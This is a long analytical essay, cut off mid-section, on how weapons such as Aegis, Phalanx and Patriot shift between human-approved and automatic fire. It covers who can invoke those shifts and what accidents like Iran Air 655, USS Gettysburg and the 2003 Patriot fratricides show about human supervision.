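# Who Raises a Weapon's Autonomy: Operator-Invoked and System-Invoked Shifts of Lethal Engagement Authority

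## What it means to raise a weapon's autonomy, and who can do it

Many weapons, especially air and missile defences, can run at more than one level of autonomy. At a low level, the weapon's computer finds targets and a person approves each shot, while at a high level the computer fires without waiting for approval. Switching from the low level to the high one raises the weapon's autonomy and moves engagement authority, the power to decide that a weapon fires at a given target, from a person towards a machine.

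Suppose a warship's missile defence is at the low level of autonomy. When the radar detects an incoming missile, the computer works out how to hit it and displays a request to fire, and the ship fires once an officer presses a button. Then eight more missiles appear, and the officer cannot read, check and approve eight requests in the time left. The ship can engage them all only if the system switches to automatic fire. The officer might switch it, the captain might have ordered hours earlier that the computer switch whenever more than four missiles are inbound, or the designers might have written software that switches when the officer seems overloaded, without an order from anyone aboard. In all three cases the weapon ends up at the same level of autonomy and fires at the same missiles, but who raised it to that level differs.

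### What a machine can take over

An engagement has six steps, and designers can automate each one separately. Sensors detect an object, and the system tracks it by joining successive detections into a path. A person or the system then identifies the object as hostile, friendly or neutral, decides whether to engage it and with what, and fires. Afterwards, sensors and crew assess whether the shot worked. If it missed, the cycle may start again.

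Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided such a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. This division has become standard, and each stage can have its own degree of automation. Detection and tracking fall mostly under acquisition, identification under analysis, the choice to engage under selection, and firing under carrying the action out. Assessment repeats acquisition and analysis.

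*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives a fielded example. THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, has fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last. The computer gathers and analyzes information and selects a response, and a person controls its execution. So the question "how autonomous is this weapon?" has at least four answers. Disputes about raising a weapon's autonomy mostly concern selection and execution, but the earlier stages matter too, because a person who approves a shot is usually judging information that the machine has gathered and analyzed.

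For any one stage there is then the matter of how much the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles by remote control, drew up the ten-level scale from which most later writers start. In brief, and in the wording that later became usual:

- Level 1: the computer gives no help and the human does everything.
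- Levels 2 to 4: the computer offers all the options, then a shortlist, then a single recommendation. The human still chooses and acts.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
- Levels 7 to 9: the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards (7), or only on request (8), or only if its own program calls for it (9).
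- Level 10: the computer decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the human.

Raising a weapon from level 5 to level 6 is a large step because it reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. An officer who is too distracted, confused or injured to act prevents the shot at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

The names for these two arrangements come from aviation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), NASA researcher Charles Billings described a pilot's possible roles as a continuum from direct control of the aircraft to management of its automation. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if the operator approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. A shorter, five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris, which MITRE's *Lessons Lost* reproduces, makes the same distinction. The human "concurs"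 at the middle level and "can only veto" at the next level up.

Writers on weapons usually describe this distinction as a human "in the loop" (consent) or "on the loop" (exception). The terms match closely, except that "on the loop" often covers any weapon a supervisor can stop, including one that fires first and reports afterwards, whereas level 6 guarantees the supervisor time to object.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent to exception, and most often gave control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality moved them towards exception. This result is hard to apply to the ship, because a missile attack brings extreme time pressure and workload, which would favour exception, but the task is also about as critical as a task can be, which would favour consent.

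### Adaptable and adaptive automation

A system's level of autonomy can change while it runs. Human-factors researchers call automation adaptable if the level changes only when a person chooses to change it, and adaptive if the machine can start the change when some trigger is met. Because those words are easy to confuse, plainer terms for the two kinds of change are operator-invoked shift and system-invoked shift.

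By the early 1990s, the US Navy was studying fighter cockpits that could change their own level of automation. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, defined adaptive automation as automation that can turn itself on or off with or without the operator's explicit consent. The programme aimed to keep a pilot's workload manageable in an aircraft that produced more information than one person could process.

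The meaning of "adaptive" has never quite settled. Mark Scerbo calls a system adaptive if both the user and the system can start changes, and Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues follow this definition in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reserve the word for changes that the system starts. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, discuss both kinds of change together. For weapons, the broader definition is probably more realistic, because a weapon able to switch itself to automatic fire would almost certainly also have a switch for the crew. The dispute is over whether only the crew should be able to make that change.

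Consent and exception can govern a change in autonomy as well as individual shots. A ship's computer might display a request to switch to automatic and wait for an officer's approval, which would then cover every missile the system fires in that mode. Or it might announce that it will switch in five seconds unless someone objects. Barnes and Grossman, in 1985 work for the US Navy that Feigh and colleagues summarise, made a related distinction between "executive logic", in which the system adapts with human approval, and "emergency logic", in which it adapts without consent, based on its own assessment of the situation.

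Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that adaptive systems, at least initially, should not take decision authority away from the operator. They list two acceptable designs, one that asks permission to switch automation on and one that warns that automation will come on unless the operator overrides it. It is debatable whether the warning design leaves authority with the operator, because the automation comes on if the operator is too busy to respond, which is the condition it is meant to relieve.

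### What could trigger a shift

A machine that changes its own level needs something to react to. Parasuraman and colleagues sorted the proposals into five types in 1992, and later work has mostly kept them:

- Critical events. Something happens in the outside world that planners specified beforehand. In one proposal for aircraft self-defence, the start of a "pop-up" weapon delivery (a low approach and then a sudden climb) would switch on all of the aircraft's defensive measures.
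- Operator performance. The system measures how well the person is doing and steps in below a threshold. In one simulation, automatic target recognition came on when an operator noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map.
- Physiological measures. Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity stands in for workload or attention.
- Models of the operator. The system steps in at the point where a model predicts that people will do badly. A basic model of this kind treats all operators alike.
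- Hybrids of these.

The trade-offs are easiest to see against a time budget, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response still works. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, which could use up a ship's entire time budget. Physiological signals respond faster and remain available when a person is thinking hard but pressing no buttons. They still involve some delay, since the brain-activity index that Bailey and colleagues used compared one band of brain waves with two others over a sliding 20-second window, updated every two seconds. As of 2007, Parasuraman and his co-authors thought nobody had reliably shown that such measures suit rugged field use.

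That leaves critical events as the natural trigger for raising a weapon's autonomy. They are quick to detect, and commanders can tie them to current tactics while planning a mission. But planners have to anticipate the events, and the trigger doesn't depend on how well the operator is coping. An enemy who works out which event is the trigger might try to cause it on purpose.

The triggers also differ in whether they are evidence about the threat, like a count of incoming missiles, or about the officer, like a pulse reading. A weapon that switches to automatic fire because the officer is overloaded gains authority for a reason unrelated to whether the objects on the radar are hostile.

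### Who, which way, and can it be undone

People who argue about "weapons that change their own autonomy" often conflate three questions: who starts the shift, whether it raises or lowers autonomy, and whether anyone can undo it in time.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. No weapon is involved. The commander picks a partly covered route and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust reveals the vehicle's position, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle drops into a consultative mode and asks for guidance, but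 the message fails to get through. It then moves to a higher level of autonomy than it had at the start, takes the detour, and receives the commander's approval partway along it.

The machine started both of the changes of level in this story. The change at the fallen tree was a downward shift, which gave authority back to the human, and the change after the failed message was an upward shift, which took it away again. So a rule against system-invoked shifts in general would forbid the vehicle to consult its commander as well as to proceed without one. People who object to weapons that raise their own autonomy seldom object to weapons that stop and ask. (Downward shifts have dangers of their own. Feigh and colleagues mention aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged when nobody expected it.)

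The commander's approval arrived when the detour was already under way. A vehicle can turn round, with some harm to the patient, but a missile in flight usually cannot. A shift in a weapon's autonomy therefore counts as reversible only if somebody can notice it, understand it and countermand it before the first shot that they would have forbidden. That person needs mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do next in that mode, and enough of the time budget left to act on that knowledge. Having an "off" switch within reach does not guarantee that the shift can be reversed in time.

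The same three questions apply when a person raises the weapon's autonomy. An officer who selects automatic fire two seconds before the first launch starts the shift but may be unable to reverse it. Designers have also given less thought to the shift back. Feigh and colleagues observe that earlier writing on triggers dealt mainly with what should start an adaptation, and much less with how long it should last or what should end it.

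### Standing authorisation

The captain's order in the opening scene, to go to automatic when more than four missiles are inbound, fits neither category cleanly, because a person chose the condition but the machine detects when it is met and makes the change. Such an order is called a standing authorisation, a rule that people set in advance and under which the machine will act or change level once stated conditions hold. The doctrine statements of Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard air-defence system, are standing authorisations.

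In the research literature, automation that follows conditions people set in advance can count as either adaptable or adaptive. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call a system adaptable if the operator defines the conditions for automation while planning the mission. They call the critical-event trigger adaptive, though it also works through conditions that people attach to tactics and doctrine beforehand. The mechanism can be the same in both cases, and the label depends on whether one looks at when the rule is written or when it takes effect.

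More depends on the contents of the rule. A captain may write a rule in the morning that covers fast, low objects from one bearing in one stretch of water, and cancel it at the end of the watch. A manufacturer may write one years before the war and leave it in the software as a default. People set both conditions in advance, but only the captain knows where the ship is and who else is nearby. It also matters whether the machine can check the condition by counting or measuring, or has to classify something, such as whether a contact is "behaving aggressively". If it has to classify, part of the judgment is left to the classifier.

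Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has developed this idea at the greatest length. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) observes that training can speed up gut reactions but not careful deliberation. She suggests that if war outpaces deliberation, people should deliberate earlier. Commanders would sign an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before signing, commanders would work with the system in trials and exercises, and in simulations that slow its decisions down enough for a person to go through them one at a time. Investigators could later compare the system's conduct with the directive.

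Devitt defers the legal and ethical content of such directives to later work and leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for a directive to hold. The medical analogy is also limited because a commander, unlike a patient, signs for other people's bodies rather than their own.

The vehicle in the evacuation story went a step further. Its orders covered a long detour, but not one with the radio dead. It filled the gap from the commander's intent (the stated purpose and desired end of the mission), as Hepworth and colleagues think a capable subordinate should. Delegation by intent lets the machine work out what the conditions would have been, rather than limiting it to the stated conditions as a strict standing authorisation does.

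### The two positions

The case for letting a weapon raise its own autonomy starts with the officer facing eight requests, who has the least attention to spare for switching on automatic fire when it would help most. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off in which shifts started by the system make it less predictable, while shifts started by the operator add to the operator's work. Pilots face the same problem when a controller changes the runway and they have to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent. An officer may also be late, hurt or cut off by a failed radio link, and so unable to switch the weapon in time, however good their judgment. A reliable trigger might even keep people in charge for longer. A crew that fears being too late will be tempted to select automatic early and leave it on all day, whereas a weapon that switches only under attack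 can wait for approval the rest of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo want humans to make the final decision where lives are at stake, but even they would allow specific tactical responses without the crew's permission in order to protect the crew.

Those who would leave the change to the operator reply that letting a machine fire is itself a decision about the use of force, and may be the last point at which anyone asks whether those eight contacts are really missiles. Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, holds that a legitimate decision to kill needs a person with time to deliberate, suitable training, good information, and accountability for the result. A weapon that changes its own level removes that person when the battle is most confused, in response to a trigger that may be wrong. The change may also leave the crew unsure what their weapon is about to do, a danger that Billings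 and David Woods raised about adaptive aircraft systems in 1994. The commander still answers for the outcome. Feigh and colleagues describe a double bind in which one party holds the responsibility while another has the authority to limit how it can be met, and a captain would be in a similar position after a shot at a level of autonomy that nobody aboard had chosen. Supporters of this view accept that the officer in the scene is overloaded, but they would respond by making the switch easier to reach and having the captain think about automatic fire before the missiles arrive.

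## Aegis and Phalanx: automatic fire that the crew switches on

Since the early 1980s, two US naval weapons have been able to fire without a person approving each shot. Aegis connects a ship's radar to its missiles and can engage aircraft and missiles many miles away. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at whatever gets through, within roughly a mile of the ship. The crew decides whether to switch on automatic fire for each weapon, and once it is on, software determines which object the ship shoots at and when. Navies usually cite these two weapons as proof that automatic fire can stay under human command.

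### How a captain sets Aegis

The fullest public account comes from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. At the core of the system is a computer called Command and Decision, which follows the statements that the Navy calls doctrine. In essence each statement is an if-then rule. The "if" part describes a track (an object that the radar is following) by such things as its speed, height, heading and identity. The "then" part sets how much of the engagement the computer does by itself. There are four settings:

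| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before a missile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Target the track, work out the firing solution, fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Prepares and fires at any track that meets the rule | Nothing, though a person can step in to stop it |

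The first three settings are management by consent. Auto-Special is management by exception, but only loosely, because the public description includes no guaranteed pause for the supervisor to object. Even in Manual, Galluch's sailors completed a simulated engagement in well under a minute by Scharre's timing, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half.

The settings apply to kinds of threat rather than to the whole ship. A captain can put aircraft under Auto SM and put cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special. The captain can also activate statements one at a time or in packages.

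Months before a deployment, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis meet as a doctrine review board and start drafting doctrine statements. They consider the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, then recommend statements for the captain's approval. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless written orders from the captain delegate that power to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre. Activation then takes seconds. For an attack too large to handle contact by contact, which the Navy calls saturation, Galluch would group statements that the crew had already tested together, so that one button brought them all up.

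The Fire Inhibit Switch is a hardware control that backs up the software. No weapon on the ship can fire unless someone has inserted the switch's key and turned it from red to green. At red, no voltage reaches the weapons, whatever Command and Decision orders. A crew arriving in a new region can therefore activate its doctrine with the key at red and see whether any local traffic would trigger it. During Scharre's visit, the sailors activated Auto-Special with the key at red, and nothing could fire until the tactical action officer turned it. Automatic fire on Aegis thus requires two separate human actions, at least when the crew keeps the key at red between engagements.

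Galluch described spending months at a time in the Gulf with all doctrine tested and ready but none active. Auto-Special exists because a watch of only ten or twelve people might already be controlling fighters, fighting off small boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. Galluch thought that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that people start to miss things when there are more.

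### One invented rule and two tracks

Real doctrine statements are secret. An invented one might go like this:

IF the track

- is within 20 nautical miles, on a bearing between 030 and 100 degrees from the ship,
- flies faster than 450 knots and lower than 1,000 feet,
- is on a heading that will bring it within 2 nautical miles of the ship, and
- carries no friendly identification,

THEN engage under Auto-Special.

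Suppose the radar picks up an object 15 nautical miles away on a bearing of 065 degrees. It is flying straight at the ship at 540 knots and an altitude of 30 feet, and it does not reply to the identification signal that friendly military aircraft answer. The object meets every condition and, at nine nautical miles a minute, is 100 seconds from the ship. With the key at green, the computer launches a missile unless somebody stops it.

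Suppose an airliner has taken off from a coastal airport on the same bearing. It is also 15 nautical miles away and heading straight for the ship, because the airway runs overhead. Its transponder sends a civilian code, not a friendly military identification, so the airliner meets the conditions on range, bearing, heading and identity. But it is climbing through 9,000 feet at 350 knots, so the rule does not apply, and the people in the combat information centre still decide how to handle the track.

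In this example the airliner's safety depends on its height and speed, which radars measure fairly well, and on which threats the captain had in mind when writing the statement. A captain who fears slow drones might add a second statement with a minimum speed of 80 knots. A friendly jet descending to land on a nearby carrier is low, slow and close, and if its identification signal is not received, it may meet the second statement's criteria just as a drone would.

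Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts this kind of code with machine learning. A deterministic rule gives a known output for a known input, so engineers can trace why it fired. This traceability is an advantage, but it helps investigators more than the pilot.

### Phalanx and its closed loop

Phalanx combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun in one mount. In its manual anti-air mode, it searches for and tracks targets and recommends firing, but an operator must press a button to fire. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires on a target, checks whether the target is destroyed, and moves to the next one without an operator's action. The crew can use a control panel to order it to hold fire. Later versions add a mode for small boats and slow aircraft, in which an operator watches through a thermal camera.

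The gun corrects its own aim through closed-loop spotting. Its tracking radar follows the incoming missile and the stream of outgoing bullets at the same time. The computer measures the angle between the two, moves the barrels to reduce it, and repeats this many times in a burst of a few seconds. A person can start or stop this process but cannot usefully take part in it.

Phalanx's test for a target is cruder than an Aegis doctrine statement. The computer checks whether the contact is closing, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. It does not check whether the contact is friendly. The logic of the test comes largely from the manufacturer, whereas an Aegis captain approves rules for a particular deployment. A Phalanx captain has to protect friendly aircraft mainly by choosing when the gun is in automatic.

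Iron Dome, Israel's land-based defence against rockets, uses a different test. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and does not engage those heading for open ground. According to most published descriptions, an operator approves the launch, but they are less clear about how far the system can run without one. The impact-point test doesn't require identifying the object, because a burnt-out rocket, unlike an airliner, follows a predictable arc. Ships face missiles that steer, so their defences must use rougher clues.

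### Iran Air 655

In the worst accident involving Aegis, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the US military's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats and making high-speed turns when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving to attack, although the ship's own recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. The captain gave permission to fire, and the ship launched two missiles.

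The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and blamed the error on stress and on the crew seeing what it expected to see. They also held that Iran shared the blame for starting the surface fight. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the accident to design decisions made long before the battle. One well-known example is that the large Aegis displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive height readings on a small screen. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, instead blames commanders' cognitive overload and suggests that more autonomy in fusing and processing the data might have prevented the shot.

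Automatic fire under the invented rule above would have spared the airliner, because the rule was for sea-skimming missiles and the Airbus was at about 13,500 feet, flying at under 400 knots. But a captain expecting F-14s might have written a rule for aircraft, and the outcome would then have depended on how that captain had chosen to distinguish a fighter from an Airbus. Work's suggestion is about the earlier stages of the task, gathering and analysing information, and one can accept all of it without wanting the computer to fire.

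### Two Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, opened fire, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri, but no one was seriously injured. According to the Pentagon's later account, the gun was in an automatic target-acquisition mode and locked on to the chaff. Some people familiar with the weapon doubt this, because Phalanx should not treat drifting chaff as a threat, and they suspect that an operator fired by mistake. No public evidence supports their version. If the official account is right, this is the clearest case of a ship's automatic mode selecting a target that no one aboard would have fired on.

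The second accident took place during an exercise west of Hawaii on 4 June 1996. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, and the ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected, and the Yugiri picked them up. Investigators concluded that the Japanese gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was clear of the gun's engagement zone.

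A person did consent to fire aboard the Yugiri, but the officer meant one object and the gun's radar had locked on to another. Consent protects people only when the operator and the machine have the same target. A weapon that selects its own aim point can aim at something the operator did not intend, even if it fires only after the operator presses the button.

### The Red Sea

From October 2023, US warships spent months within range of Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen, and more than thirty of the ships took part in the fighting. The campaign has been the longest combat test of Aegis so far.

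On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile of that type covers a mile in about six seconds, so the gun was probably in automatic mode. The Navy has not said publicly which mode it was in or whether anyone pressed a button.

More is public about USS Gettysburg. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first aircraft's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at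 it.

The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. This was not absurd on its face. The strike group had launched its first attack on Yemen hours earlier, the Houthis had answered sooner than expected, and the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ, a defence news site. But nearly every source of information that could have corrected the crew was faulty or missing:

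- The ship's friend-or-foe identification equipment had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had performed badly for weeks.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, so that its own helicopter could land.
- Observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft were already back.

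Most of this list comes from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which also reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group.

Investigators held the captain chiefly responsible and called the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training, weak backup from the crew and a lack of cohesion across the group, and mentions no equipment fault. But Navy officials told TWZ that they had spent over $55 million since the incident fixing Aegis deficiencies, and that the identification problem affected cruisers and other ships.

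None of these accounts identifies the Aegis setting in use. The findings refer throughout to the captain's decision to engage, so Auto-Special seems unlikely, but Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM would all be consistent with that description. The public also doesn't know how often ships in the Red Sea activated Auto-Special, for how long, or how many of their interceptions it made. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the debate relies heavily on Aegis as its example of well-supervised automatic fire.

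### Who raises the autonomy?

No public evidence suggests that Aegis or Phalanx can switch itself to automatic fire. A person activates the doctrine, turns the key or selects the gun's mode. The shift is therefore operator-invoked, and the common description of these weapons is accurate but incomplete.

Switching on Auto-Special decides only how the ship will treat a class of objects. The shot comes later, and its timing and target depend on which track first meets the conditions. Work draws the same line between semi-autonomous weapons, where a person chooses the target before activating the weapon, and autonomous ones, which select the target after a person activates them. How much human judgment such a standing authorisation carries depends partly on how long it has been active. A captain who activates a statement when missiles are already inbound has come close to choosing the targets,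 while one whose statement has been running for three days has chosen only a category of target.

Mixing settings further complicates the question of who invokes a shift. Suppose a captain has aircraft under Auto SM and anything low and fast under Auto-Special. A sailor must act before the ship fires at a contact flying at 5,000 feet. If that contact dives and accelerates, it meets the Auto-Special statement, and the ship moves from consent to exception for that contact without anyone aboard doing anything. For the ship as a whole, the captain made the change by activating both statements, but for the sailor watching that contact, the shift was system-invoked. Whether this difference matters probably depends on the sailor's mode awareness, meaning whether the sailor knew where the boundary between the two statements lay.

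Even so, the captain plays a real part. Galluch called doctrine a way of ensuring "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". A crew that has written and tested its own rules has also done much of the early deliberation that Devitt recommends. Scharre contrasts this with the Patriot crews of 2003, who chose among a few modes whose rules others had written years before. Phalanx is closer to Patriot in this respect.

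### Has supervision become nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, including Aegis on the Vincennes. They argue that human control of such systems has lost its meaning in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, given the speed of the systems, the complexity of the tasks and the demands placed on them. And over decades, each newly automated function has left operators a little less to decide, so active control has turned into passive supervision. The remaining role, which they call "minimal but impossibly complex", gives operators little to do for most of a watch and then requires a judgment in seconds on a picture that software has assembled.

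Bode and Watts say that meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, where it is weak, and what the situation outside is, and to be able to question the machine's output instead of trusting it. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient. They also worry about the precedent set by air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use. They argue that this everyday practice has made a small human role seem normal without any government having to defend it.

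Scharre's earlier paper for CNAS, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), draws a related conclusion from industrial accidents: people who do not understand what a system is doing cannot correct it, even if they have the controls to do so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had full authority to intervene but took two hours and twenty minutes to discover a valve that had stuck open, because their instruments did not show it.

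Galluch and Work reply that on a warship, a trained team under an experienced captain supervises the system. Galluch had served for eighteen years before taking command of a destroyer. Automatic fire stays off until the crew expects a fight, and Work adds that both Aegis and Patriot can quickly revert to human control. Refusing automation would not preserve human judgment if a dozen people facing a saturation attack failed to notice some of the missiles. Despite worrying about valves, Scharre accepts much of this argument. In the U.S. Army's *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the idea that Aegis is already an unsupervised autonomous weapon, saying it would become one if the crew set Auto-Special, pointed the ship at enemy territory and left.

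Neither side has enough evidence for its position. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something went wrong in each, so the cases can show how supervision fails but not how often. Galluch described good practice from a training centre, years before ships spent months under fire in the Red Sea. Bode and Watts do seem right about the conditions for control, since the Gettysburg's captain had all the authority that the naval reply relies on but did not understand the situation well enough to use it well. The same case counts against treating human approval of a shot as the safeguard, because approval adds little if the track is wrong and nobody knows it.

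The crew also failed to call a prompt halt that night. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and, according to Air Force Times, almost five minutes passed after the first report of the engagement without the battle watch captain ordering a cease-fire. An officer supervising Auto-Special against a low-flying missile would have well under two minutes to order a halt.

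## Patriot in 2003: two friendly aircraft shot down

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch radar screens. It reports to a battalion command post, often many miles away. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and appear to have stopped them all. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. An officer may have set off the shot at the F/A-18 with an order meant only to get the launchers ready.

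### What the crew decides in each mode

Patriot's computer sorts the objects on its radar into classes such as aircraft, cruise missiles, tactical ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. It classifies each object partly by its flight profile and partly by whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The soldiers see the result as a symbol on a screen.

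In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years' experience as an Army engineering psychologist to describe the two engagement modes. Semi-automatic mode works by consent, so the system fires only after an operator approves, while automatic mode works by exception, so it fires unless an operator intervenes. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

An Aegis captain can write rules for a particular stretch of sea, but once Patriot's automatic mode is on, operators have few ways to influence which tracks the computer engages. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are much easier to confuse.

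When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for semi-automatic control. The Army came out of the war with more confidence in the mode than Hawley considers warranted. Even then, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

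### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, gives the fullest official account of the loss of the second Tornado.

As the Tornado began to descend from about 18,000 feet, its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's screen showed an incoming missile heading straight at the soldiers. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched. Their missile killed both men on board instantly.

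The Board traced each step to an earlier problem. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world rather than on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though loading them might not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

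The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The Board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

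The Board's eight contributory factors include "autonomous Patriot battery operation". Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters, whichever engagement mode it was in. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an internal Army briefing on the lessons of the war recommended manual operation. It supports this with the line "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", but that line may well have used "autonomous" in the same sense, to refer to isolated batteries.

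Other accounts of the Tornado differ from the Board's in several ways:

- US Central Command, which ran the war, put the misidentification down to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence by the crew. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Board's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.
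- Early reports suggested that the airmen had strayed from their cleared zone or left the transponder off. The Board found that they had followed the published speed and height procedures and had not switched it off.
- Army sources told Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, that the radar had shown a cruise missile. The Board's summary and Hawley both describe an anti-radiation missile.

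None of these accounts specifies the engagement mode. The Board's summary says that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests but does not prove that a soldier acted to launch it.

Two days later an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar seemed to be targeting the aircraft, and damaged the radar. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover. If so, they had raised the weapon's autonomy themselves and then left nobody to supervise it. Other accounts do not mention which mode the system was in.

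### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any more launches. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Someone would have to return a launcher to ready before the computer could fire it.

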